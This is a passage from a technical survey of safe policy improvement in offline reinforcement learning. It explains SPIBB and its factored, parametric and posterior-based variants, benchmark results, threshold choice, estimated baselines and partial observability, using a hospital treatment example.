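Since the required counts are impractically large, Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds indirectly. They picked a threshold for ordinary SPIBB, computed its margin under the original theorem, and found the two lower thresholds at which their own formulas give the same margin. They then ran SPIBB with all three thresholds, 1,000 times for each dataset size, on the five-by-five grid, Wet Chicken (also 25 states) and Resource Gathering (376 states).

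On the grid, SPIBB needed about half as much data to begin improving on the baseline with the beta threshold as with the original threshold. On all three benchmarks, the required dataset size fell by roughly as much as the threshold did.

These results show that SPIBB still works with lower thresholds on these problems, but they don't test the guarantee. Matching the margins also means little when they are all vacuous. In our example, a threshold of 20 corresponds to a margin of 128 under the original theorem. The beta formula gives at most 80, even with no data, so matching the margin would lower the threshold to zero and turn SPIBB into Basic RL.

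### Factored models

A hospital often knows something about the structure of its problem, and it can use this knowledge to learn about one state from data on another. Simão describes a method for this that he and Matthijs Spaan first published in 2019. It applies when several variables describe the state and each variable's next value depends on only a few of them.

His example is heating three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature depends only on the current temperatures of those two rooms. One can therefore predict it by pooling all observations with the same temperatures in the first two rooms, whatever the temperature in the third. If each room has five temperature levels, each estimate uses data from five states.

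The algorithm, Factored SPIBB, estimates each variable separately and multiplies the results to get the probability of the next state. It lets the policy change an action in a state only if every estimate involved has enough observations. For variable X, the required number is

m = ( 2n²/ε² ) · log( |Q| · 2^|dom(X)| / δ ),

where n is the number of variables, |dom(X)| is the number of values X can take, and |Q| is the number of separate distributions to estimate. The exponent is now the size of one variable instead of the whole state space. The factor n² is the price, because the errors of the n variables add up and each may use only an nth of the permitted total.

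SysAdmin, one of Simão's test problems, has eight computers in a ring, each either working or not, so there are 256 states. There are 9 actions. If a computer's next status depends only on the action and the current statuses of that computer and its two neighbours, there are 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 distributions to estimate. At δ = 0.05, each distribution needs 687 × 2/ε² observations, more than the 188 × 2/ε² that ordinary SPIBB needs for each state-action pair. But each distribution pools observations from 32 states, so the total data required falls by a factor of about nine.

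Pooling also lets the policy choose an action that the baseline never takes in a given state, if the data include that action in similar states. Ordinary SPIBB cannot learn anything when a deterministic baseline collected all the data, but Factored SPIBB improved on such a baseline in SysAdmin. In Taxi, a standard 500-state problem in which a cab must pick up and deliver a passenger, the baseline was partly random. Factored SPIBB improved on it with 20 or more trajectories, while ordinary SPIBB needed at least 50.

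The thresholds in these experiments were between 10 and 50. Simão chose the smallest values that kept the results safe, which a hospital could not do because it requires a simulator. In SysAdmin, 10 observations per distribution correspond to an L1 error bound of ε = 11.7, but the L1 distance between two distributions can never exceed 2.

The method depends on the independence it assumes. Laroche and colleagues' grid, for instance, does not factor into a row and a column, because each move changes only one of them, whereas a factored model would predict diagonal moves. When the dependencies are unknown, the algorithm can learn them from the same data. In problems that factor well, Simão found that learning them still took less data than ordinary SPIBB and came close to the version with known dependencies.

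### Transition probabilities shared between pairs

State-action pairs may also share transition probabilities when the state does not split into variables. For example, a robot may slip equally often on every floor tile, or a component may fail with the same probability in every configuration of a machine. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* represents such knowledge by labelling transitions with formulas such as p and 1 − p, where p is unknown. If two pairs have the same set of labels, the algorithm adds up their counts and uses the total to estimate the probabilities and to decide whether the pairs reach the threshold. It does not combine the counts of pairs that share only some of their labels.

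This would reduce the 33 million most if all 100 pairs of the 25-state problem shared a single distribution over four outcomes, much as moves in the grid do. Once that one distribution was estimated well enough, no pair would remain bootstrapped, so the tighter bound for an ordinary MDP would apply. With known rewards, a margin of 0.1 would then require about 1.8 million pooled observations, or 18,000 per pair. With 20 observations per pair, the margin would be 3.0, which is still more than any possible loss.

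The paper also removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, it computes the best policy's return if the least favourable possible next state always followed, and its return if the most favourable one always did. If a treatment can return at most 2 under the most favourable transitions, and the hospital can get at least 3 from the same condition under the least favourable ones, no optimal policy uses that treatment. This requires knowing only the rewards and which transitions are possible.

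A finer test compares the formulas themselves. If one action reaches a good state with probability p and another with probability p², the first is better for every p between 0 and 1, which comparing best and worst cases can't show. Checking such statements automatically was too slow to be practical. On the five-by-five grid, one solver took six hours to show that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

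The experiments covered five problems with 1,024 random seeds each and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man and had no effect in the other three problems.

Pooling also made bad runs worse. In three of the problems, the mean over the worst runs fell below the baseline, and it fell further with pooling than without, because one wrong estimate then affects many pairs. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the effect. The paper notes that all these losses stayed within the guaranteed margin, but in rock-paper-scissors that margin was about 41 at a threshold of 200. A win scores 1 and a defeat scores −1, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40 over 20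 rounds. In Taxi the margin was 2,895.

### Why pooled counts weaken the proof

Besides estimated probabilities, SPIBB's safety proof requires N∧ recorded runs of every extended action that the policy may choose, including what happened afterwards under the baseline. The paper states that pooling leaves the proof unchanged because it only merges identical experiments, but this reasoning covers only the estimated probabilities.

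Suppose a hospital knows that transfers succeed equally often between all its wards. It has recorded millions of transfers, but only two were to the newest ward. Both of those patients recovered, although the true recovery rate there is 0.3, compared with 0.6 for patients who stay where they are. Pooling the transfer data makes a transfer to the newest ward count as well observed. Treatment in that ward is bootstrapped, so the policy leaves it unchanged, but its estimated recovery rate is 1.00, so the algorithm transfers everyone. The probability that both patients recover is 9 per cent, which exceeds δ = 0.05, so the guarantee fails even with millions of pooled observations. Ordinary SPIBB would have counted only the two transfers to the newest ward, so it would not have transferred more patients there.

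Factored SPIBB has the same weakness. The problem disappears if, after pooling, every action the new policy can take is above the threshold, as in the best case with one shared distribution. Otherwise the hospital needs another reason to trust its estimates of what follows a newly permitted action.

### Uncertainty sets from a posterior

The third approach replaces the worst-case inequalities with a posterior distribution. The usual prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like imaginary observations added to the real ones. The hospital can draw thousands of possible transition distributions from the posterior for each state-action pair and build its uncertainty set around them.

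Suppose 100 patients received a dose, and 50 got better, 30 stayed the same and 20 got worse. If these conditions have values of 10, 6 and 0, the estimated value of the next state is 6.8. The table below shows how far the true value could lie below this estimate, with a failure probability of 0.05 shared among 100 state-action pairs. The last two rows use a uniform prior over the three conditions.

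| Uncertainty set | Largest drop in expected value |
|---|---|
| L1 bound, 25 possible next states | 3.5 |
| L1 bound, three possible next states | 2.2 |
| Smallest L1 set with enough posterior probability | 1.8 |
| Posterior set for these three values only | 1.3 |

The third set must cover errors in every direction, while the last ignores errors that do not lower the expected value, such as a shift from "unchanged" to a mixture of "better" and "worse" with the same average. Drops of this kind are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so the last row requires about one seventh as much data as the first.

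Petrik and Russel's algorithm, RSVF, keeps adjusting its sets because a set fitted to one value function may be too small for another. For each value function in use, a set only has to contain one distribution that is as bad as the chosen posterior quantile, so it need not contain P*.

In the 25-state problem, a posterior bound at each state-action pair requires about 170,000 observations per pair for a margin of 0.1. This calculation bounds both policies' errors at all pairs simultaneously. It takes the standard deviation of the next state's value to be 0.31 everywhere, the largest constant value possible when returns lie between −1 and 1. It still assumes that the errors at all pairs are in the harmful direction, and this assumption accounts for most of the 170,000 observations.

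### Testing one finished policy against the posterior

The percentile criterion does not make this assumption. Optimising it is NP-hard, but testing one finished policy is easy. The hospital draws a thousand complete models from the posterior, computes the returns of the new policy and the baseline in each, and counts how often the new policy falls short by more than ζ. The hospital can run this test on a policy learned from the same data, because the posterior is conditional on those data.

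With a single decision, 20 observations can be enough for this test. If the standard treatment is known to cure 60 per cent of patients and an alternative has cured 16 of 20, the probability that the alternative is worse is about 4 per cent under a uniform prior.

With many decisions, the errors at different state-action pairs are independent in the posterior and partly cancel. Suppose both policies spread their time evenly over the 25 states and never take the same action in any state. With the same standard deviation of 0.31, about 760 observations of each pair are enough to keep the probability that the estimated return difference is off by more than 0.1 in a given direction below 5 per cent. Fewer are enough if the policies often agree.

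| Method, 25 states | Observations per pair for a margin of 0.1 | Margin at 20 per pair | What it needs besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB theorem | 33 million | 128 | Data collected by the baseline |
| Two successors | 18 million | 96 | The same, and a repaired proof |
| Two successors, beta distribution | 13 million | 63 | The same, and a prior |
| Posterior bound at each pair | 170,000 | 9 | A prior |
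| One distribution shared by all pairs | 18,000 | 3.0 | Knowledge that the pairs share it |
| Posterior test of one policy | 760 | 0.6 | A prior |

SPIBB needs its minimum count only at state-action pairs where the policy may change, while the last three methods need theirs at every pair that either policy uses regularly. Only the posterior test gives a margin below 2 at the counts used in practice, and its margin of 0.6 is still three times the largest improvement available on Laroche and colleagues' grid. At such counts, the prior also has a large effect on the result. A uniform prior over 25 possible next states counts as 25 imaginary observations per pair, more than the 20 real ones, so the hospital would have to know in advance which next states are possible.

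## What safety costs in improvement: the experiments

The thresholds in the theorems are too high to meet in practice, so everyone who runs SPIBB uses a much lower one, and only experiments can show how much improvement is lost at a given threshold.

### The trade-off in SPIBB

SPIBB is the same as Basic RL at N∧ = 0 and returns the baseline when N∧ is very high. Raising N∧ only adds constraints, because a threshold of 20 permits every policy that a threshold of 50 permits. The improvement predicted under the estimated model therefore never increases as N∧ rises, and it eventually falls from Basic RL's predicted gain to zero. The theorem for strict SPIBB guarantees this predicted improvement minus an error term proportional to 1/√N∧.

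A higher threshold lowers both the hospital's predicted gain and the error term. Quadrupling the threshold halves the error term. The true improvement is usually greatest at an intermediate threshold.

Once N∧ is fixed, ζ and δ only describe the remaining risk, so a hospital that wants a smaller δ must accept a larger ζ or raise N∧. In HCPI, by contrast, δ is part of the test, so a smaller δ makes the algorithm keep the baseline more often.

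### Averages and worst runs

Suppose algorithm A improves the return by 0.10 on 99 datasets out of 100 and lowers it by 0.40 on the other, while algorithm B improves it by 0.02 every time. A has the higher mean improvement, 0.095 against 0.02. But a hospital has one dataset and deploys one policy, so it also needs to know how bad the result can be on an unlucky dataset. The 1%-CVaR, the mean over the worst 1 per cent of runs, is a loss of 0.40 for A and a gain of 0.02 for B. An algorithm that always returned the baseline would also beat A on this measure, despite never improving the return, so experiments have to report both the mean and the CVaR.

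Neither number is the failure probability in the guarantee. If the 1%-CVaR is at or above the baseline, at most 1 per cent of runs can fall below the baseline. The converse does not hold, since A has a very poor 1%-CVaR but still just meets the guarantee at δ = 0.05. For single decisions, Sawarni and colleagues measure the failure probability directly. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, they report the average gain and how often the algorithm returns a policy worse than the baseline, and how often a better one.

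### The gridworld benchmark of 2019

Laroche and colleagues ran the first large comparison on their five-by-five grid, with 100,000 datasets at each size from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They tuned each competing method on the true environment.

| Method | Chosen setting | Mean return | Worst 1 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | None | Above the baseline, far from the optimum | Very poor, even on some large datasets |
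| HCPI | δ = 0.9 | Slightly above Basic RL on larger datasets | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP, without its test | δ = 0.1 | Below Basic RL | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Reward-adjusted MDP, without its test | Penalty coefficient 0.003 | Among the best | Catastrophic on small datasets |
| Strict SPIBB | Several thresholds | Close behind the best | Safe, except with a low N∧ and 10 trajectories |
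| Relaxed SPIBB | Several thresholds | Among the best | Above the baseline |

On this grid, with N∧ = 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe. Their caution meant they needed more data to improve, but they still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

The competing algorithms' settings are far from those their theory requires. For the reward-adjusted MDP, Laroche and colleagues put the theoretical penalty coefficient at about 100, over 30,000 times the value that worked. The robust MDP would have needed at least 50,000 trajectories to pass its safety test.

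HCPI fared worst in this respect. A failure probability of δ = 0.9 means a confidence of 10 per cent. At that level the critical value in Student's t-test is about −1.28, so the supposed lower bound lies 1.28 standard errors above the estimate and favours policies whose estimates are noisy. Laroche and colleagues also changed the procedure by comparing eleven mixtures of the baseline and a learned policy on the test data and returning the one with the highest bound, instead of testing a single candidate. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how HCPI performs at a confidence that a hospital would accept, where it would presumably have been safer and improved less.

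### Why plain optimisation can stay unsafe with more data

Basic RL needs a value for state-action pairs that never occur in the data. Laroche and colleagues used the lowest possible value, because the highest led to awful policies. As a result, Basic RL avoids an action with no observations but relies fully on the estimate for an action observed once. The first observation of a bad action can therefore make the policy worse.

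Suppose the baseline takes one inferior action one time in 10, another one time in 100 and a third one time in 1,000. The first has about two observations after 20 visits to the state, the second after 200 and the third after 2,000. Collecting ten times as much data provides enough observations to judge one action, but by then the next has only about two. A sensible baseline takes worse actions less often, so the actions that appear in its data last are also the most harmful.

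When the grid experiment used data from a uniformly random policy, no action was rare and Basic RL became safe. The reward-adjusted MDP no longer improved on Basic RL, and HCPI had more difficulty improving on the baseline. SPIBB's worst runs were still better than those of the other methods, but it was not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories.

Strict SPIBB now did slightly better than the relaxed version, which had previously been ahead. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed version normally benefits because the policy that collected the data tends to choose better-than-average actions, a bias that a random policy lacks.

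### Random environments and the quality of the baseline

Their second benchmark draws a new environment for each run. Every state has four actions, each of which can lead to any of four next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching a final state, which is chosen to be as hard to reach as possible. The best policy's return averages about 0.6. The number of states is 50 in the main text but 25 in the appendix. Fifty is more likely, because Nadjahi and colleagues and Scholl and colleagues both use 50 in their versions of the benchmark. According to the appendix, preliminary results depended little on this number.

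A parameter η sets the baseline's quality, which would match a uniformly random policy at η = 0 and be optimal at η = 1. Laroche and colleagues build the baseline by softening the optimal policy so that it sometimes takes worse actions, then shifting probability from the best action to random others until the return reaches its target. They normalise scores so that the baseline gets 0 and the optimum gets 1.

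With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), caution reduced improvement without increasing safety. Basic RL and the reward-adjusted MDP had the best mean performance and were also the safest. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), relaxed SPIBB had the highest mean performance, followed by the reward-adjusted MDP, then strict SPIBB, with Basic RL close behind. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, only the two SPIBB algorithms were close to safe. Relaxed SPIBB was safe at every baseline quality in the main comparison, and became slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 only when N∧ was very low.

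Laroche and colleagues point out that a normalised score of −0.5 is still a good result at η = 0.9. The baseline has already covered 90 per cent of the distance from a random policy to the optimum, so a policy with this score has covered 85 per cent. Their further claim that the theory predicts such a loss overstates what the theorem shows. With N∧ = 10, its margin exceeds 180 before the estimated improvement is subtracted, so it permits any loss.

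Changing η changes two things at once. A strong baseline leaves less room for improvement, and it also rarely takes bad actions, which misleads Basic RL. The grid experiment separates the two effects by keeping the baseline the same and making only the data random. Basic RL then became safe, so data coverage must account for a good part of the difference. Before deciding how cautious to be, a hospital should therefore check how many actions have only a handful of observations. It can count these from its own records without knowing how good its protocol is.

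### Penalties and restrictions compared in 2022

The 2019 ranking changed that same year, when Soft-SPIBB beat both versions of SPIBB on random environments. Scholl and colleagues later compared nine methods over 10,000 runs on each of two problems.

The first experiment uses the random environment with 50 states and η = 0.9. The baseline is derived from the optimal policy, so it reflects information that no real baseline would have. To offset this, the experiment turns one ordinary state into a second rewarding final state after the baseline is constructed, so the baseline doesn't account for the new reward.

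The second, Wet Chicken, is a five-by-five stretch of river that ends in a waterfall. A boat gets more reward the closer it stays to the waterfall, but if it goes over, it starts again upstream. The current is stronger near one bank and the turbulence is stronger near the other, so the risk of an action depends on the boat's position. The baseline steers for the middle of the river and then paddles back against the current, but takes a random action 10 per cent of the time.

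The comparison includes DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration), a 2010 method that estimates the standard deviation of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it from that value. Scholl and colleagues chose the following settings by grid search.

| Method | Use of uncertainty | Setting, random environments | Setting, Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-adjusted MDP | Penalty | 0.05 | 2 |
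| DUIPI | Penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN | Lowest value below a count | 3 | 3 |
| Strict and relaxed SPIBB | Restriction | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Restriction | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Restriction | 1 | 0.5 |

On the random environments, the two penalty methods had the best mean performance with 20 or more trajectories. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Basic RL followed, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, Basic RL did worst overall, and the reward-adjusted MDP and R-MIN did very poorly with few trajectories. DUIPI did badly with fewer than 100 trajectories but better than every other method with more. The whole SPIBB family did very well on small datasets, where it stays close to the baseline.

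On Wet Chicken, the reward-adjusted MDP again had the best mean, and DUIPI and Basic RL had the worst. In the worst runs, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB came first, followed by Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB, while Basic RL was too low to appear on the chart. Within the SPIBB family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did best on both problems and both measures, so on this evidence it supersedes the two algorithms of 2019, but it has no proof of safety. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has one and did almost as well as the version without, so the extra condition behind its proof reduced performance only slightly.

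Scholl and colleagues conclude that penalties give better mean performance than restrictions but do worse in the worst runs. The reward-adjusted MDP, for example, subtracts κ/√N from each reward, where κ is the penalty coefficient and N is the number of patients who received that dose. The double dose, with two recoveries in two patients, scores 1 − κ/√2, and the standard dose, with 121 recoveries in 200 patients, scores 0.605 − κ/√200. The double dose therefore wins whenever κ is below about 0.62. A lucky enough estimate can overcome a fixed penalty, whereas SPIBB with N∧ = 10 limits the double dose to 1 per cent of patients whatever its observed recovery rate. But a penalty also allows a treatment with a large, real effect to be adopted early, which raises the mean.

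The best settings also varied less between problems for SPIBB than for the reward-adjusted MDP. The best penalty coefficient for the reward-adjusted MDP was 0.003 on the grid, 0.05 on the random environments and 2 on Wet Chicken. This coefficient is in units of reward, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, it must be too. SPIBB's threshold is a count, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, and its best values were 10 and 7. A hospital that borrows a setting from elsewhere therefore takes a smaller risk with SPIBB than with the reward-adjusted MDP.

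### Whether caution is ever optimal

These rankings depend on the problems chosen, and theory confirms that they must. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse a single choice among k treatments, where treatment i has n_i recorded outcomes with an average of μ̂_i. They consider rules that choose the treatment with the highest

μ̂_i + α/√n_i.

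A negative α gives a cautious rule, and α = 0 gives Basic RL. A positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours treatments that little is known about.

All three kinds are nearly optimal in the worst case if α is not too large in either direction. Each has a largest possible expected loss, compared with the best treatment, of roughly 1/√n_min, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n_min is the smallest count. No rule can do much better, because the record is not enough to determine whether the least-observed treatment is the best one.

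No rule can be close to the best in every environment, either. Xiao and colleagues construct pairs of environments with two treatments in which a rule that does very well in one must do much worse than necessary in the other. In that other environment, the rule's loss can be compared with the smallest loss achievable by a rule that is nearly optimal in the worst case, and the ratio between the two has no upper limit as the data grow. In their simulations with 100 treatments, cautious rules did best when the data contained one good treatment many times and all others rarely, while optimistic rules did best when the data contained the bad treatments often and the good ones rarely.

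Hospital records usually resemble the first case. Even if the well-observed treatments were a random selection, the cautious rule would have a smaller loss bound than the optimistic one more often as the number of treatments grows. The share of selections for which this holds rises from half with two treatments to at least 99.6 per cent with ten, five of them well observed. These are upper bounds, not actual losses, but the simulations showed the same pattern.

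Xiao and colleagues also find a criterion that favors the cautious rule over the other two. They divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value in that environment. By this measure, the cautious rule is optimal up to a factor of √log n, where n is the total number of observations, but Basic RL and the optimistic rule are not.

Safe policy improvement supplies a more direct reason, because it measures loss against the baseline instead of the best treatment. Suppose each average lies within b_i of the true value μ_i, and the rule picks the treatment j with the highest μ̂_j − b_j. Then, for every treatment i,

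μ_j ≥ μ̂_j − b_j ≥ μ̂_i − b_i ≥ μ_i − 2b_i.

Averaged over the baseline's choices, the cautious rule loses at most 2 Σ π_b(i)b_i against the baseline. If the baseline collected n records, treatment i has n_i ≈ π_b(i)n of them. With b_i = β/√n_i, a treatment's error grows like 1/√π_b(i) as the treatment becomes rarer, but its weight in the sum is π_b(i), so rare treatments contribute little. The total loss is at most 2β√(k/n), however unevenly the baseline spreads its choices.

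Basic RL has no such protection, because its loss depends on the error of the treatment it picks. In the two-dose example, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives an error bound of 0.10 for the standard dose and 1.05 for the double dose. The cautious scores are 0.50 and −0.05, so the cautious rule keeps the standard dose. This calculation covers only a single decision, as do the results Xiao and colleagues prove. In a sequence of decisions, the errors also affect which states patients reach.

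### Comparisons since 2022

Later experiments add methods such as DPRL, but no single benchmark covers every method. In the most recent comparison, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) ran SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield that removes dangerous actions. They tested on random environments, Wet Chicken, Frozen Lake (an eight-by-eight grid with holes) and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, using 1,000 runs and thresholds of 3 or 7.

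With little data, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst runs. With plenty of data, the difference largely disappeared. In the maze, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake with small datasets, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal, so they earned no reward.

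The comparison does not isolate the value of caution. The shield uses extra information about the environment, and in all four problems the unsafe states carry negative rewards, so avoiding them raises the return. The comparison also omits basic RL, although the baselines in three of the problems were half random and data from them may well suit plain optimisation. The worst 1 per cent of 1,000 runs is only ten runs, compared with 100 for Scholl and colleagues and 1,000 for Laroche and colleagues.

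### Choosing N∧ without a test environment

The successful thresholds in these benchmarks range from 3 to 20. Laroche et al. and Scholl et al. found theirs by running each learned policy in the true environment, which a hospital can't do.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) notes that, for a given ζ and δ, a binary search finds the N∧ that the theorem requires. But that value is in the millions, and the formula includes the estimated improvement, which itself depends on N∧.

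A small calculation suggests why much lower thresholds work. Suppose the hospital knows that the standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and switches to an alternative whenever the alternative's recorded cure rate is higher.

| Observations of the alternative | Chance of a wrong switch if it cures 30 per cent | Chance of a wrong switch if it cures 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
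| 10 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.8% |

Ten or twenty observations nearly eliminate the large mistakes but leave many of the small ones. In a benchmark with many states, gains in other states can outweigh the small mistakes, so the worst runs still look safe. A hospital with only a few possible changes, each offering a small gain, can't rely on such gains and needs a higher threshold. Noisier outcomes also call for a higher threshold.

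In the grid experiment, too high a threshold reduced improvement on small datasets but had little effect on large ones, so this error matters less as data accumulates. Too low a threshold led to losses of a kind that a hospital might not notice for years. A hospital that is unsure which threshold to use should therefore choose the higher one.

The hospital can also choose the threshold from its own data. It fixes a list of thresholds in advance, say 200, 100, 50 and 20, and uses the data from half of its patients to learn one policy for each. It then tests the policies against the baseline on the other half, in that order, and stops at the first failure. It deploys the last policy that passed, or keeps the baseline if none did. The hospital can deploy a policy worse than the baseline only if the first such policy on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Each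 test can therefore use the full δ without a correction for multiple testing.

How well the procedure works depends on the test. Importance weights fail over long horizons, although they stay closer to 1 for the cautious policies at the start of the list, which resemble the baseline. But the gains from those policies may be too small to detect, and the procedure stops at the first gain it misses, before the hospital reaches a better policy. A posterior test avoids importance weights but needs a prior and several hundred observations of each pair. The benchmarks of 2019 and 2022 instead tuned N∧ on the true environment, so their results don't account for the data this selection would need or the improvement it would sacrifice.

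## When the assumptions behind the guarantee fail

The guarantees so far allow for limited data, but they hold only if their premises are true, and a hospital cannot check some of those premises from its records. If one is false, more data can make an algorithm more confident in the wrong policy.

### A baseline that nobody wrote down

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, but a hospital usually knows only which doses its doctors gave, not how likely they were to give each one. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates these probabilities by counting. If 30 of 100 patients in some condition received a dose, its estimated probability is 0.3. If a condition does not appear in the data, every dose gets the same probability.

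SPIBB relies most on the estimated baseline in rarely observed conditions, where the estimate is least reliable. Suppose only one patient in the record has a certain condition, and that patient received the double dose, which the doctors give to one patient in a hundred. The estimated baseline then gives the double dose to everyone with this condition. SPIBB copies it because a single observation is below any sensible threshold.

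Their theorem covers any algorithm that guarantees a margin ζ with failure probability δ when the baseline is known. With the estimated baseline, the margin becomes

ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( ( 3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ') ) / (2n) )

and the failure probability δ + 2δ', where n is the number of recorded trajectories and the user chooses δ'. In the running example, with 100 state-action pairs and δ' = 0.025, the added term is 5.0 for 10,000 patients. It falls to 1 only with about 250,000.

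Raising N∧ does not reduce this term. Simão and colleagues point out that it cannot, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. The term depends on the number of patients, not the number of recorded days, because one patient's days are not independent of each other.

The proof first compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, then compares the estimated baseline with the true one. Each comparison contains a plausible but unproven step. The first applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the data, on the grounds that it could have done so. But that guarantee covers a baseline fixed in advance, and the estimated baseline depends on the data. The second comparison needs the visits in the dataset to resemble those that the estimated baseline would produce.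 The proof relies on the argument that the two are positively correlated, and so must be closer than they would be for an independent dataset, but it gives no derivation.

In practice, estimating the baseline did little harm on random environments with 50 states and a strong baseline. Over 250,000 runs, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly better averages with the estimated baseline than with the true one. By chance, the estimate favours good actions in some states and bad ones in others, and the new policy can steer towards the states with good actions and away from those with bad ones. On very small datasets, however, SPIBB's bad runs with the estimated baseline were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline itself. They matched the bad runs of SPIBB with the true baseline at around 100 trajectories.

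The loss was larger in a helicopter simulation with continuous positions and speeds, where states cannot be counted and a trained classifier had to predict the baseline's actions. The true baseline had a return of 2.27.

| Recorded transitions | Algorithm | Mean return, true baseline known | Mean return, baseline estimated | Runs that beat the baseline, known | Runs that beat the baseline, estimated |
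|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | SPIBB | 2.85 | 2.29 | 93% | 58% |
| 3,000 | Soft-SPIBB | 2.99 | 2.48 | 99% | 76% |
| 10,000 | SPIBB | 3.34 | 2.97 | 99% | 97% |
| 10,000 | Soft-SPIBB | 3.54 | 3.30 | 100% | nearly 100% |

With 3,000 transitions, the estimated baseline had a return of only 1.47. SPIBB improved on it by 0.82, which was barely enough to match the real baseline, and 42 per cent of the runs fell short of the real baseline.

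### A state that leaves something out

In a Markov decision process, the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose instead that an infection has two equally common strains that no test can tell apart. Drug A always cures the first strain and drug B always cures the second. Treatment lasts at most two days, and the doctors switch drugs if the first drug fails, so they cure everybody. The record of 1,000 patients lists only whether each patient is still infected.

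| Situation | Drug A: doses | Drug A: cures | Drug B: doses | Drug B: cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Second day, after A failed | 0 | – | 400 | 400 |
| Second day, after B failed | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| All infected patients together | 900 | 500 (56%) | 600 | 500 (83%) |

A learner that treats "infected" as the state estimates a cure rate of 83 per cent for drug B, so it gives drug B on both days. Its model predicts that 97 per cent of patients will recover, but only half do. No count threshold prevents this error, because both drugs are well observed, and data from a million patients would produce the same percentages.

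The remedy here is to remember which drug has already failed. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* generalises this to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the decision-maker sees only an observation that depends on the hidden state. A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory is limited to a fixed set of nodes. One rule chooses an action from the current node and observation, and another updates the node. The method treats each pair of node and observation as a state, counts transitions between these pairs, and runs SPIBB on them. When the memory stores the last drug, the rows of the table become separate states and the learner makes no mistake.

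The assumption that a limited memory suffices replaces full observability. Every history longer than some length k must be equivalent to one of length at most k, meaning that each action has the same expected reward and the same probabilities of what follows. The SPIBB theorem then holds with node-observation pairs as states. The term 2^|S| becomes 2^|Z|, where |Z| is the number of possible observations, because the next observation determines the next node.

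With 25 observations and a memory of the previous one, there are 26 × 25 = 650 such states. The logarithm in the SPIBB bound increases only from 25.6 to 28.9, so the required threshold N∧ rises by 13 per cent. But the same data is now spread over 26 times as many states, and remembering one more observation would multiply the number of states by 26 again.

The experiments used 500 datasets of each size. In a maze where a memory of two observations is almost enough, SPIBB was reliable even with N∧ = 5, and only its worst 1 per cent of runs fell below the baseline. The other two problems do not satisfy the premise for any k. In one, a voicemail system can ask whether the user wants to keep a message, receives a noisy answer, and then saves or deletes the message. When the baseline had no memory, SPIBB without memory ended up worse than the baseline even with plenty of data, and raising N∧ alone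 did not fix this. With a longer memory and N∧ = 50, it improved reliably.

The example of the two strains shows why extra data can lead to a worse policy here. Suppose the doctors keep no notes and toss a coin between the drugs each day. They cure 75 per cent of patients, while the recorded cure rate for each drug is 50 per cent. Once both drugs pass the threshold, SPIBB's policy gives every patient the drug with the slightly higher estimate, and the recovery rate drops to 50 per cent. Randomising had partly made up for the lack of notes, but it has no benefit in the estimated model, so SPIBB drops it.

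Memory does not help if the doctors act on something the record never shows. Suppose half the patients look severely ill at the bedside. Drug A cures 50 per cent of these patients and 90 per cent of the others, while drug B cures 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Drug A is better for both groups, but the doctors give it only to the severe cases. The record therefore shows a cure rate of 50 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Giving everyone B on the basis of this record would lower the overall recovery rate from 65 to 50 per cent. The finite-memory method excludes such cases by assuming that the baseline depends only on the recorded history. A hospital can check this assumption only by asking its doctors.

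### Conditions that change over time

Suppose resistance to drug A spreads while the hospital collects its data, so that its cure rate falls steadily from 80 to 50 per cent, while drug B's stays at 60. A's average cure rate over the record is 65 per cent. With 1,000 patients on each drug, a switch to A would typically pass a t-test at δ = 0.05, even though A is already the worse drug and its cure rate is still falling.

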